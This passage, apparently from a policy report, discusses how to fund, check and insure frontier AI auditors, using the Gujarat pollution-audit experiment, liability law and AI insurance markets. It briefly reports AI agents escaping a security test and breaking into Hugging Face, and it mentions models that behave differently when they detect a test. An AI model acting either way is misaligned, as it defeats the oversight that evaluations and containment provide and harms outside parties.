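The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks of a random 20% of the auditors' readings, and these colleges were not allowed to audit the factories. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit,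 the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at factories that still chose their own auditors, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose values low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

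The table gives approximate results for all eight pollutants in this comparison.

| | Factory chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reforms eliminated about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, but some auditors still cheated. For airborne particles, 39% of the assigned auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-check readings.

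About six months after the last audits, factories with assigned auditors also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories and falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Water pollution accounted for most of the improvement, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

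The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator responded with a closure warning or a power cut more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit. An accurate AI audit would likewise change little unless a regulator, customer or insurer acted on bad results.

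Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which of the reforms worked

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They had too few factories to test each reform separately, and they expected some reforms to fail on their own. Back-checks, for example, would do little if factories could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business.

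Reported pollution at factories with assigned auditors rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. The researchers did not randomize the timing of the bonus, so something else could have caused the increase, but reported pollution did not rise similarly at the other factories. At factories that chose their own auditors, reporting was more accurate when the colleges had recently back-checked another of the audit firm's clients. This suggests that the threat of a check matters even without the other reforms.

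Differences in which firms joined the program do not fully explain the results. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at factories where the researchers had assigned it. Higher pay alone is also an unlikely explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, so an auditor who did not fear a back-check would have made more money by continuing to cheat.

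The reforms did not include lawsuits. The most an auditor could lose directly was 17,500 rupees per audit, the gap between the highest and lowest rates of pay, though auditors may also have feared losing their certificates. The experiment is good evidence for changing who chooses and pays auditors and for checking their work, but it did not test whether damages would have worked as well.

### Levies and pools run by a regulator

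Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay AI auditors without relying on the companies they audit. An industry body could collect a levy, a regulator could run a funding pool, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could pay, or insurers could hire the auditors. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these yet because there is so little evidence, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

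If developers with a combined annual revenue of $50 billion paid a levy of 0.1% of it, the pool would receive $50 million a year, enough for 25 audits at $2 million each. A developer would owe the same amount whatever its auditor concluded. The body running the pool could also decide how thorough the audits should be, so a developer could no longer save money by choosing a superficial one.

Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year and all did much the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI from outside the companies. Their organizations also specialize, with Apollo Research mainly testing for deception, for example, and SecureBio assessing biological risks. A pool could draw lots among the qualified teams for each part of an audit and let a developer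 object to a team on security grounds. Assignments should probably last several years, since Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

A pool would make auditors depend on whoever ran it for their income. A government that ran the pool and wanted a popular model released quickly could pressure them much as a developer might. The Illinois Act also requires the developer to retain the auditor, so a state-run pool there would probably need new legislation.

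### Why paying for each fault can fail

Whoever runs a pool must also decide what to reward. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to explain why a payment for each unsafe developer caught might not last, even though it seems sensible.

In the model, private regulators resembling IVOs choose between good testing, which costs one unit per developer and catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, and poor testing, which costs nothing extra and catches nobody. Developers see which kind of testing they face before deciding whether to work safely. The government offers the regulator 1.2 units per developer under one of two rules. A "bounty incentive" pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe developer. A "vigilant incentive" pays unless the regulator misses an unsafe developer. The table shows the regulator's resulting profit or loss.

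| How developers behave | Bounty, good testing | Bounty, poor testing | Vigilant, good testing | Vigilant, poor testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safely only if testing is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

When developers respond to the quality of testing, a regulator that invests in better testing deters them from working unsafely. It then catches no one, so it earns no bounties and loses its investment. Regulators learn to stop investing, and developers become unsafe again. The vigilant incentive pays the regulator for deterring unsafe developers, and the regulator loses that payment if it tests poorly and lets them through.

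The vigilant incentive has weaknesses too. If developers work safely whatever the regulator does, poor testing is more profitable, so regulators test less carefully. If developers are always unsafe, even good testing loses money, because the regulator oversees two competing developers and keeps the payment only if it catches both. A larger payment would encourage more testing, but it could also slow low-risk development.

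Bova and colleagues also assume 50 regulators and 50 developers that gradually copy whatever has worked for others, though they acknowledge that large companies may plan further ahead. Frontier AI has far fewer regulators and developers. The model is therefore more useful as a warning against bounties than for deciding how large the payment should be. Gujarat's second-year pay worked somewhat like a vigilant incentive, because every auditor received a fee but lost part of it if the back-checks contradicted its readings.

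### How back-checks could work for AI

A government can withhold a vigilant payment only if it learns what the auditor missed. Accidents would eventually reveal some failures, but back-checks can find poor work before anyone is hurt.

In Gujarat, half of the back-checks took place within ten days of the audit, at the same spot and with the same methods. A second auditor of an AI system could repeat a sample of the tests in the same way if the developer had kept an exact copy of the model and its settings. Judgments about how managers make safety decisions would be harder to check, because two careful auditors might disagree.

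The second auditor also needs access. The Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Developers must keep each unredacted report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years, but the state might not be able to use those reports for a back-check. Lawmakers could fix this by giving the second auditor the same access and confidentiality duties as the original auditor.

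The penalty must be large enough to offset the chance that a shortcut goes undetected. Suppose an auditor can save $200,000 by skipping some tests. If 20% of audits are back-checked and each check has a 50% chance of finding the shortcut, the auditor has a 10% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed $2 million. The hypothetical auditor with $20 million in assets could pay that. The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker incentive, since an extra month of testing would cost the same auditor $200,000 but reduce its expected lawsuit losses by at most $20,000. Frequent checks with moderate penalties can therefore deter an auditor too small to pay for a disaster.

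Back-checkers will sometimes be wrong. If they faulted 2% of the sound audits they checked, a careful auditor would lose an average of $8,000 per audit to undeserved penalties, which it could add to its fee. Collusion between back-checkers and auditors may be a greater danger. Duflo and colleagues caution that the colleges in Gujarat might have begun colluding with auditors if the program had lasted longer, and frontier AI evaluation is a small field in which many people know one another.

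Government institutes that don't compete for audit fees could do the back-checks. Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors," with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. They model it on the board that has overseen American corporate auditors since Sarbanes-Oxley.

### The case for making auditors pay damages

Even an honest back-check by a second auditor can miss a serious problem if the agreed tests are poor, because both auditors will run the same tests and reach the same wrong conclusion. An auditor that must pay when harm follows a clean opinion has a reason to develop better tests.

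In *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (1993), the accounting theorist Ronald Dye treated an audit as giving investors both information and a possible claim on the auditor's wealth. Richer auditors therefore have more reason to be careful. But if courts require proof of fault, an auditor that has met the accepted standard gains little from exceeding it.

The law professor Frank Partnoy proposed dropping that requirement in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001). Gatekeepers (auditors and others whose approval helps a company sell securities) would owe a percentage of whatever the company paid for securities fraud, however careful they had been. Each gatekeeper would choose and disclose its percentage, subject to a legal minimum of perhaps 1% to 5%. In *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform* (2004), John Coffee, also a law professor, favored stricter liability with a cap. A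 gatekeeper would owe at most a multiple of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from that client.

Suppose a developer pays $400 million in damages and had been paying its auditor $2 million a year. If Partnoy's rule applied to AI and the auditor had accepted a 5% share of the damages, it would owe $20 million. If its liability were instead capped at ten times its annual fee, the most it could owe would also be $20 million. With damages of $1.6 billion, the 5% share would rise to $80 million, but the cap would still be $20 million. Because the cap is tied to fees, an auditor that earns more from a client, and so has more reason to please it, could also lose more from a wrong opinion.

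### How liability could backfire

Auditors who fear large claims may turn away the developers that most need an audit. In Illinois, a developer that nobody would audit could not comply with the law, so auditors as a group could end up deciding who may operate. Where audits are voluntary, such a developer would go without one.

Suppose a client brings an auditor $300,000 a year in profit. After thorough testing, the auditor still sees a 2% chance that the system will do $100 million of damage, for which the auditor would be liable regardless of fault. It has only $20 million in assets to lose, so its expected loss from giving a clean opinion is $400,000, and it refuses. Refusing may be right, but the auditor would refuse even if the system's benefits were worth far more than the $2 million of expected harm, because it has no financial reason to consider them.

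A small group of assessors can also refuse to accept liability. In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act removed a rule that had protected rating agencies from a form of liability when bond issuers quoted their ratings in official documents. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Issuers of asset-backed bonds had to include ratings in those documents, so new sales stalled. Within days, the SEC told Ford Motor Credit that it would not enforce the requirement, and the agencies went on selling ratings without the new liability. Frontier AI auditors are also few and hard to replace, so a legislature that imposed heavy liability on them might have to back down too.

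A cap would make refusals less likely. If the auditor in the example could owe at most $10 million, a clean opinion would cost it an average of $200,000, less than the profit from keeping the client. The cap would also slightly weaken the auditor's reason to test. The extra month of testing would save it $10,000 in expected damages instead of $20,000, but both amounts are far less than the $200,000 the testing would cost. For an auditor with so few assets, the law would need back-checks to encourage care whether or not it capped damages.

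Proportional liability limits an auditor's payment to its share of the blame. If a court found the auditor 30% responsible for $100 million of damage, the auditor would owe $30 million, even if the developer was bankrupt. This protects auditors from paying for their clients' wrongdoing, but the victims could lose the other $70 million. The $30 million payment would still bankrupt an auditor with $20 million in assets.

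The state could cover losses above a cap on the auditor's liability. An auditor with $20 million in assets might pay the first $10 million, and the state would pay whatever else victims could not recover from the developer or its insurer. Covering losses above $20 million would not make the auditor less careful, because it could never have paid them. Covering the $10 million between the cap and its total assets would somewhat reduce its incentive to be careful, so the state should be able to recover that money from an auditor that knowingly skipped required tests.

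### What happened when patients sued a certifier

EU member states authorize organizations called notified bodies to assess whether products, including some AI systems, meet EU rules. Article 31(9) of the EU AI Act already requires these bodies to take out "appropriate liability insurance" unless the member state assumes the liability under its national law or is itself directly responsible for the assessment (European Commission, *Article 31*, text as of July 27, 2026). The article sets no minimum amount of cover.

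Article 31(9) covers high-risk AI systems, such as some used for biometric identification, but not audits of general-purpose models, which the Act regulates in a separate chapter. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must use independent evaluators if they can find qualified ones. Article 31(9) does not require those evaluators to insure themselves.

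Liability insurance helps victims only if the law makes the policyholder liable. Winau, Kaiser and colleagues found in *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems* that the 2021 draft of the AI Act did not explicitly make notified bodies liable to injured people. They illustrated the possible consequences with a case about breast implants.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, was responsible for assessing the company's quality controls. The manufacturer became insolvent, so a German patient sued TÜV Rheinland for inadequate monitoring. In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled that a notified body's duties exist partly to protect patients. But it found that EU law does not itself entitle an injured patient to compensation, and left that question to national law. The patient lost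 in Germany's highest civil court later that year.

In a later case about the same implants, that court considered whether patients could rely on the contract between TÜV Rheinland and the manufacturer. German law sometimes lets a contract protect outsiders. One condition is that the paying party has a legitimate interest in protecting them that way. Winau and colleagues explain that the court found no such interest, because the manufacturer had wanted the assessment to sell its product. The court left open a claim for breach of laws meant to protect patients. In France, however, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the scandal broke.

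AI audits could raise the same problem. A developer that hires an auditor because the law requires it will have much the same motive as the implant manufacturer, and people harmed by a faulty system will usually have no contract with the auditor. The manufacturer also hid the industrial silicone from its certifier, so the courts had to consider how hard a certifier must look for deception. That question would be easier to answer if the contract specified the assurance level and the checks required to meet it.

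### Whom victims could sue in the United States

American audit laws have more rules about who may audit than about what auditors owe after a mistake. Illinois is the main test case because the comparable frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The engrossed text of the Illinois Act does not require insurance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the Act and New York's law both expressly bar private lawsuits to enforce them.

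A bar of this kind normally blocks only claims under the Act itself, so an injured person could still try to sue the auditor for ordinary negligence. American courts have long hesitated to let people who aren't an auditor's clients sue it over financial losses. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim against a company's accountants, partly because it feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class."

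Claims for physical injury have sometimes fared better than claims for financial loss. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a shopper who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. Someone injured in a cyberattack on a hospital might use a similar argument against an AI auditor, but a business that had only lost money would probably find that argument harder to make.

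The claimant would still have to prove that the auditor was careless. Levi and colleagues explain that the Illinois Act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which a court can compare with the auditor's work. But frontier AI auditing has few settled standards, so each side could hire experts to describe a different one.

Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting good-faith auditors from some legal claims if they follow established best practices, as long as this does not leave a gap in liability. Lawmakers could avoid such a gap by stating who may sue an auditor, for which failures and up to what amount, and by requiring the auditor to carry insurance for that amount.

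## Insurers as a check on developers and auditors

An insurer that covers a developer or an auditor loses money when its client's mistakes lead to a claim, so it has reason to check how careful the client is. Some reformers would therefore let the insurer, rather than the developer, choose the auditor. The insurer would use the audit to decide what cover to offer and at what price, and it would pay if the auditor missed something important.

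### Why an insurer might want a strict audit

An insurer loses money if it charges too little for a risk and loses clients if it charges too much. Suppose several developers each want a $500 million liability policy. Careful developers have a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, and careless ones have a 3% chance, so the insurer expects to pay $5 million a year for a careful client and $15 million for a careless one. If half the developers are careful and the insurer charges everyone $10 million, the careful ones may leave, and the insurer would then lose an average of $5 million a year on each of the others. It would therefore have good reason to buy a $1 million audit that reliably told the two groups apart.

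The insurer can also choose who does the audit. Weil suggests that it could employ specialists or hire an independent firm, which would then answer to a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong. Gujarat's successful reforms also took the choice of auditor away from the companies being audited, although no insurer was involved.

Insurers may pay for more thorough testing than an auditor would choose to do, because they can have more to lose. In the earlier example, an extra month of testing cost $200,000 and lowered the chance of a $1 billion harm by one in a thousand, but it reduced the auditor's expected losses by at most $20,000. An insurer that had sold a $500 million policy would reduce its expected losses by $500,000, so it would pay for the extra month. If the policy were for less than $200 million, the insurer would save less than the testing cost and would skip it.

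The insurer must then be able to act on the result. It can charge more, insist on a fix or refuse cover. In the first example, a developer that becomes careful saves $10 million a year in premiums. That would justify spending $8 million on better security, but not giving up $100 million by delaying a release. Refusing cover is a stronger threat, but only if the developer can't operate without insurance.

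An auditor's own liability insurer could check the auditor in much the same way. It could read a sample of the working papers, require back-checks, and raise the premium if they turn up problems. Again, this works best if auditors can't do business without insurance.

A liability insurer pays only what its client legally owes, which may be much less than the harm. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms generally limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Under such terms, a customer that paid $1 million and lost $50 million could recover at most $1 million, so the insurer would have little reason to prevent the other $49 million in losses. The limit would not bind people who never signed the contract, but they would still have to win in court.

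### From company accounts to AI developers

The accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed a similar arrangement in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Under his proposal, called financial statement insurance, a company would insure its investors against losses from misstatements in its accounts. The insurer would choose and pay the auditor, and the company would publish the premium and the amount of cover. If one company paid $1 million for $100 million of cover and another paid $4 million for the same amount, investors could infer that the insurer trusted the first company's accounts more.

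Ronen's idea remained a proposal, so there is no evidence of how it would work in practice. It also relied on investors, who could sell their shares if a company had little cover or paid a high price for it. Many of the people an AI system could harm have no dealings with its developer and no comparable way to pressure it.

Weil's July 2026 proposal would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, because developers, like auditors with few assets, gain little from insuring against damage they could never pay for. Insurers would judge the AI systems, a job that other proposals give to IVOs, while the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil says Congress could do this by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers.

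Insurers would base premiums on what they can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deploys its models. They would charge extra where the risk was unclear, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to examine. Policies would last a year and cover all the developer's operations. Routine updates would need no new policy, but the insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it). These reassessments would partly solve the problem of audit opinions that go out of date within weeks.

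Weil claims that the government could oversee all this without expertise in AI. But it would have to set the minimum amount of cover, and choosing sensibly between $500 million and $50 billion requires some view of what the systems might do. Weil also wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he wants public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Officials would need AI expertise for that oversight. One of Weil's own objections to licensing IVOs is that such expertise is in short supply, a problem his mandate would reduce but not remove.

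A mandate could also require insurance that nobody sells. Weil argues that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for its practices, the system is working. That is persuasive if the premium is high because the developer is careless, but less so if insurers refuse everyone because they don't understand the risk, since careful developers would then have to stop too.

### What made earlier insurers useful

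In 1894, fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment, a new technology that could burn down the buildings they covered. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark now appears on billions of products. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who paid for its mistakes. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, much as developers pay AI auditors. In his view, the manufacturer-funded arrangement still works because the buyer of an electrical product is usually the person it could hurt, so buyers demand a mark they can trust. But a rogue AI model might attack a company that had never bought anything from its developer.

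Insurers also developed inspections for steam boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold policies that included visits from an engineer, who could look for corrosion and test the safety valve. What insurers learned from one explosion often applied to other boilers of the same kind. AI auditors have a harder job because a test of one model may reveal little about the next.

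Clear liability helped too. Most American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, regardless of fault. According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices might have improved without insurers, so the whole fall can't be attributed to them. But workplace injuries were common enough for insurers to learn quickly which precautions worked, and employers could not easily argue that someone else should pay.

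Even Weil warns that a financial stake alone does not make an insurer a good judge of safety. In his reading of this history, insurers judged safety well when cover was compulsory, clients kept part of each loss and the insurer had enough capital to pay claims.

### When insurance outweighs moral hazard

An insurer improves safety only if its checks outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) offers a framework for predicting which effect will be larger. The first step is to ask why companies would take too little care without insurance, and the second is to ask whether insurers can correct this.

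Insurance has the most room to help where companies start furthest from the right level of care. Suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on precautions but would spend only $60 million without insurance. Once insured, it would cut this to $40 million if nobody checked, but the insurer's conditions raise it to $85 million. Insurance has then increased spending on precautions by $25 million. If the developer would instead have spent $95 million without insurance, and $75 million with insurance but no checks, conditions that raised spending to $85 million would still leave it $10 million lower than without insurance.

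Trout thinks frontier developers, left to themselves, would invest far too little in safety. They are racing for market share, and rivals can copy their safety research without paying for it. A serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, but each developer would prefer the others to pay for preventing one. The developer most willing to press ahead may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, a version of the winner's curse.

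In Trout's framework, insurance adds little where customers already punish carelessness, as they often do when a product fails them. It can add most for catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. He therefore prefers a mandate that requires large amounts of cover for catastrophic harm only, rather than modest cover for everything. He also wants the mandate to encourage a single specialized insurer for the major developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders.

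A sole insurer of AI developers would gain more than one of several competing insurers from research that makes all developers safer. Suppose a $10 million research project would cut the industry's claims by $20 million. An insurer with a fifth of the market would save only $4 million, so it would not pay for the project, but a sole insurer would save the full $20 million.

A mutual also gives developers a reason to watch one another. If five equal members shared a $1 billion claim, each would lose $200 million, including the four that had done nothing wrong. But the member that caused the harm would also lose only $200 million, so the mutual would have to charge careless members more. Trout argues that a mutual would be independent enough to do this because no single member would control its board. So few members might, though, agree to hold one another to lax standards. The mutual would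 also need its own staff to examine its members' systems, because no developer would let a rival see its secrets.

Trout would forbid developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurance company that covers only its owner. If a developer puts $500 million into a captive, its victims may be more certain of compensation, but no outsider has a financial stake in the developer's safety. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored captives. A captive can buy reinsurance, and an outside reinsurer might want an audit, but a developer wanting to avoid scrutiny could keep the whole risk in the captive.

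Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would benefit from rules that increased demand for AI insurance. He says he completed the research before he joined and that AIUC did not fund it, and the mutual insurer he favors might compete with AIUC. Still, his reasons for expecting insurers to do well deserve as much scrutiny as an auditor's reasons for expecting audits to work.

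### The warning from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to do little to make most AI systems safer. They base this on more than two decades of cyber insurance, in which insurers struggled to price the risk of attacks or get clients to prevent them.

Cyber insurers started with little data. American companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. Insurers later built up records of their own claims, but attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI incidents to be at least as hard to track, partly because a victim may never learn that an attacker used AI.

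Insurers also had trouble telling careful clients from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed whether a client had set up its defenses properly. Many kept using them because clients and brokers disliked closer inspection and could go to a less demanding competitor. The same pressure makes paid auditors lenient, and it may be hard to avoid wherever developers can choose among insurers. Most premiums depended on a client's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often did not get a lower premium.

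Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved, since they now scan clients' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain defenses, such as a second proof of identity at login. He adds that insurers can test AI systems cheaply before anything goes wrong, which they could not do with nuclear reactors. But agreement among insurers does not prove that they require the best defenses. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers often lack good evidence about which defenses work best, even in their own claims records. CSIS also says that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' precautions well enough to discipline clients.

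Trout also replies that crude pricing can still do some good. If a premium rises with the size of a developer's business, the developer pays more as it deploys its systems more widely, which discourages reckless growth. That may be true, but if the premium is the same however the audit goes, neither the developer nor its insurer has much reason to pay for a thorough one.

Most worryingly, some cyber insurers helped suppress investigators' findings after an attack. They supplied lawyers who kept the findings out of written reports and sometimes withheld them from the client. This could reduce the insurer's payments while leaving the client as vulnerable as before. Trout accepts that this happened and sees changes in the law as the only remedy. He wants the law to require companies to disclose incidents and to make developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of negligence, so that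 they would gain nothing by hiding evidence of it. Schwarcz and Wolff also favor mandatory reporting, but they would rely on it more than on liability.

Insurance for executives could create a similar problem. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who serves on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes use a safety problem reported inside a company as grounds to deny cover to the company's directors, according to Hindustan Times. Some executives would fix such problems faster, but others might prefer not to hear about them.

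Cyber insurance shows that an insurer can profit for years without knowing which of its clients are careful. This doesn't prove that the insurance made companies less safe, since the insured companies might have done even worse without it.

### The market in late 2026

According to Hindustan Times, the broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent," meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Insurers that cover AI harm unintentionally have no reason to ask for an audit of the AI system.

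Insurers are responding mainly by preparing to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions in July 2025. One removes generative AI from a business's general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Carrier Management (2026). According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April.

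An often-quoted figure overstates the retreat. Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed by mid-2026, a number from the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage. According to Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, the figure counts state-level records in force, out of 4,078 identified through July 31. One insurer that filed the same wording in 40 states could therefore account for 40 records. Insurers also do not have to use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, told regulators it wanted the option but has said it has no current plans to use it.

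Some insurers, however, are offering cover for AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Startups such as AIUC, Armilla and Testudo specialize in AI insurance. Insurers often simulate how a system will be used before they cover it, which amounts to an audit for their own purposes.

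CSIS puts the highest limits on these specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per client. At $50 million, the insurer in the earlier example would save only a quarter of what the extra month of testing costs. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would exceed the $200 million threshold if one insurer held all of it. But several insurers usually share a policy that large, and each might leave the testing to the others unless they agreed to split the cost.

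The new policies have gaps too. Hunton, a law firm, describes some that cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems whose behavior the client can't explain. The black-box exclusion could rule out most frontier models, since even their developers can't fully explain how the models behave.

Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry shared data and agreed on standards. They recommend that insurers use clients' existing audit reports to speed up their own assessments. This would save money, but if the developer chose and paid the auditor, the insurer would be relying on an auditor with a conflict of interest, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. The insurer should at least pay for back-checks before relying on such a report.

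In the prospectus for its stock market listing, published in late October 2026, Anthropic warned that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the damage (quoted in the National Law Review). It also said it might be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company has promised some uncapped indemnities.

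Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, as saying that long lists are common. The warning is therefore weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence about the insurance market, because it agrees with what brokers and insurers say.

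### Why an audit helps more with small losses than large ones

An auditor can measure a common failure by testing for it. If a system makes 3,000 typical decisions in a row without a serious error, an insurer can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. The auditor would need about 300 million tests without a catastrophe to show with the same confidence that the system fails catastrophically less than once in 100 million uses. Even those tests would prove little if the catastrophe depended on a clever attacker, or on a model that behaved differently when it detected a test.

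An insurer also learns much faster from claims when losses are common. Suppose it covers 1,000 businesses that use AI, half with good audits and half with poor ones. If a business's yearly chance of a claim is 1% with a good audit and 3% with a poor one, the insurer should see about five claims a year from the first group and 15 from the second, and it will soon know whether the audits predict claims.

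An insurer can't learn the risk of catastrophe at frontier developers from its claims record. Suppose it covers ten developers and does not know whether each has a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in 1,000 or three in 1,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% likely in the first case and 74% likely in the second. If the insurer initially thought the two cases equally likely, it would be only 55% confident in the lower figure after those ten years.

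The insurer also has less reason to care about the largest losses, because its policy has a limit. The table uses invented probabilities to show yearly figures for a developer that has a $500 million policy and faces a routine loss and a catastrophe.

| | Routine loss | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | $10 million | $100 billion |
| Yearly chance | 50% | 0.1% |
| Expected damage | $5 million | $100 million |
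| Insurer's expected payment | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Public's gain from halving the chance | $2.5 million | $50 million |
| Insurer's gain from halving the chance | $2.5 million | $250,000 |

The catastrophe accounts for about 95% of the expected damage but only 9% of the insurer's expected payments. If it cost $2 million to halve the chance of either loss, the insurer would demand the precaution against the routine loss and ignore the one against the catastrophe, which is worth 20 times as much to the public. A low premium would therefore mostly reflect the developer's skill at avoiding routine losses.

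Weil accepts that premiums will reveal little about extreme risks, but he argues that many precautions reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a security test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Better containment might have prevented that break-in and could also prevent something far worse. But the overlap is only partial, and an insurer that mostly paid claims for data leaks and faulty advice would have little reason to fund tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

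Weil proposes filling part of the gap with punitive damages after near misses. If a break-in did $5 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, a court could add $100 million to the award. The developer would then pay for the risk it took even though the catastrophe did not happen. But the court would need a credible estimate of that chance, and experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of 100. Some states also forbid insurers from paying punitive damages, so the extra award there would give the developer a reason to reduce the risk but not its insurer.

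Trout is more optimistic than Weil about rare disasters. He argues that insurers price them fairly well when they cover them knowingly and have a lot to lose, because they then study how a disaster could happen instead of waiting for claims. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government report at the time put it at once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. This is impressive, but it is a single case, and reactor designs changed far more slowly than AI models do.

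Much of the disagreement depends on the size of the policy. With a $20 billion limit, the insurer in the table would reduce its expected losses by $10 million if it halved the chance of catastrophe, so it would pay $2 million for the precaution. Nobody sells an AI developer a policy close to that size. An insurer with $2 billion in capital could sign one, but like a small auditor, it couldn't cover its liability after a catastrophe.

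## Government cover for losses too large for insurers

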